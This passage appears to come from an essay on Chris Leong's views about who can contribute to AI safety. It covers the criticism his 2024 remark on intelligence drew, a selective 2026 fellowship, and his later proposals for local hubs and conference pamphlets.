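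In August 2024, a few months after stepping back from AI Safety ANZ, Leong (2024) argued in *The Bar for Contributing to AI Safety is Lower than You Think* that people who do no groundbreaking research can still be valuable members of the community. He wrote that they can give feedback, listen well and support others emotionally, and that the field had grown so fast that there were too few mentors to do all this. He thought humility and a willingness to keep learning could partly make up for lower intelligence, though only above some baseline.

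That last remark drew most of the criticism. A commenter called huw said it would discourage the people Leong wanted to reassure, because many good members already doubted that they belonged. Kyriacos also asked why Leong had brought up intelligence at all. Leong replied that Kyriacos was an excellent marketer and smarter than Kyriacos made out, and conceded that he might have said more about volunteering. Under the LessWrong copy of the post, a commenter cited a survey in which alignment researchers and effective altruists overestimated by about 2.5 times how much others valued high intelligence. If that is right, huw had good reason to worry about the remark's effect.

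Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that the bar is low for contributing but not for being hired. This distinction helps explain why the organisers of the 2026 fellowship wanted a "small group" of people they described as "immensely talented". Their selectiveness need not mean that Leong had changed his mind since the 2024 post. He never claimed that everyone could do the most demanding work, and in 2022 he had already described the community that might solve alignment as one of unusually able people. In his post about conferences that October, he wanted follow-up programmes to serve the most talented attendees.

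A selective fellowship also makes sense if only a few people can make a real difference, as long as the organisers search widely for them. They tried to keep the pool of applicants broad by telling people that hardly anyone is the ideal candidate and that they shouldn't rule themselves out. The main change since 2022 was in the fellowship's place in the field. Newcomers now had other ways in, and competition for jobs was much stiffer, so there was less reason to give places to people who only wanted an introduction.

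In more recent comments, Leong has argued for new local hubs, partly because many talented people will never get much funding and being around others helps them do more. In March 2026, in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a thread he began in 2019, he proposed that people hand out pamphlets at effective altruism conferences. He thought new ideas had lost one of their main routes to a large audience because the conferences had fewer talks and more private meetings. When another user asked why a recent conference had restricted handouts, Leong didn't know, but guessed that some people had been pushy about advertising their services.
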